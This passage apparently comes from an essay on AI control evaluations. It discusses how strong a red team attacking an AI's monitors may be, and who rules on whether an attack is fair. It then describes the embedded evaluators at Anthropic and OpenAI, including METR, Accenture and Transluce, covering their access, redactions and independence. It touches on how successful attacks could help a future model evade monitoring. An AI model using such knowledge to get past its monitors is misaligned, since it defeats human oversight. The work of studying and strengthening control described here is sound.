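New evidence can also justify a weaker red team, for example if a better test shows that the model can't do something the judge had assumed it could. But the company should be slower to weaken the red team than to strengthen it, because a successful attack may be irreversible.

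### Evaluators inside the companies

A judge from outside the company would have less to lose by delaying a release. OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection "against self-confirmation". In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with far more access than such evaluators usually get.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman promised them employee-level access. Both companies then signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is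 safe* (2026) warned that evaluators had much less power than the companies they assessed and no uniform rules to rely on.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

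Anthropic's own proposal for regulation is stricter. The Decoder reports that the proposal would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping". Preventing this would also matter when evaluators rule on whether an attack is fair. If five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of mistakenly calling a fair attack unfair, a company that can choose among them has a 67% chance of finding at least one who makes that mistake.

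METR has a stronger position at Anthropic. In October, six of its staff received roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need the company's approval to publish.

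The first results show that redaction can still hide a lot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said this was to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. A report on a control evaluation would probably need even more redactions, because details of successful attacks could help a future model. But a company could often publish its red team's affordances without revealing the attacks, which would let readers judge whether the team had been too weak.

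OpenAI's four assessors have narrower terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and monitoring systems. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that only OpenAI uses.

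Critics told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat, and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. The company replied that no standards existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) to the company's control over who assesses it and whom they can interview.

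Employees may also be reluctant to help. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, evaluators will often depend on staff who feel free to talk to learn what a model can read or which safeguards people skip.

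OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors again, thezvi reports, so someone will again have to decide what the attackers may know and do. Permission to publish lets an evaluator criticise the limits OpenAI sets, but it doesn't give the evaluator the power to stop a deployment, which the judge has in the proposal by Balesni and colleagues. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to that judge is its board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can take disputes to the committee and will give it an unredacted report. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had the authority to delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns.
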